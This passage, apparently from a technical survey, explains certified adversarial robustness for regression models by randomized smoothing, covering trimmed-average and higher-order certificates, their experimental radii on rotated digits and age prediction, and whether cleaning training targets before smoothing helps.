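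Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) removed that restriction in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* by discarding a share α of the outputs at each end before averaging. If they discard the ten highest and ten lowest of 50 outputs, and at most ten of the 50 are unacceptable, every remaining output lies in the acceptable range, and so does the average. When each output has a 90% chance of being acceptable, the trimmed average has a 99% chance. In the example above, each copy now needs only an 85.5% chance of being acceptable, and the radius grows from 0.52 to 0.63.

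Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, object that these methods record only whether each output is acceptable, which discards information about how the function changes. They also object that the acceptable range is centred on the base model's output, although the deployed prediction is the smoothed one. Their certificate limits how far the smoothed prediction itself can move. If C is the variance of the outputs over the noisy copies and G is the slope of the smoothed function, an attack of size R changes the prediction by at most

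√(C − σ²G²) × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + RG.

The last term is the change along a straight line. The first term allows for any deviation from that line, and it is zero if the function is linear. The certified radius is the largest R for which the total stays within the user's tolerance.

They tested a version that also uses the known range of the outputs. On 100 rotated MNIST digits, with a tolerance of 10 degrees in the predicted angle, the average certified radius was 0.210, compared with 0.120 for the trimmed average and 0.090 for their own method without the slope. When predicting age from photographs, with a tolerance of six years, the average certified radius was 2.15 against 0.82, and the trimmed average certified nothing for 59 of 100 images.

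These certificates are less secure than those for classification. Zhang and Frank estimate C and G with confidence intervals that are accurate only for large samples, and an attack broke two of the 100 certificates they checked. They measured correctness separately, and at a radius of 0.15 on the digits, 95% of predictions were both certified and within 10 degrees of the true angle.

### Cleaning targets before smoothing a regressor

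Input cleaning is already used in regression. *FS-IQA* (2025), on certified scores for image quality, discusses denoised median smoothing, which uses the median of the outputs instead of their average. The regression certificates above start from a trained regressor, regardless of its training targets. An analyst could therefore train a network on preprocessed targets and then smooth it without changing either proof.

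Smoothing already removes some of the noise that a preliminary estimate would remove. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 noisy targets at evenly spaced inputs on the unit interval, and the noise in the targets has standard deviation 0.1. Smoothing with σ = 0.05 averages over the equivalent of about 177 targets, which reduces the noise in the prediction to about 0.0075. Cleaning the targets first would therefore do little to improve the prediction itself.

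Training on estimated labels would still improve the certificate. The memorised noise raises the variance C, and the certificate has to allow for attacks that exploit that noise. If the true function is 2x and the tolerance is 0.1, the Zhang and Frank formula gives a radius of about 0.033 for the network that memorised the noise and 0.050 for one that matches the true function.

When inputs have seven coordinates, the same smoothing noise averages over the equivalent of less than one training input, so smoothing removes almost none of the memorised error. A preliminary estimate can average over much wider neighbourhoods, but this adds bias. If the network learns that bias, smoothing will not remove it and the certificate will not reveal it.
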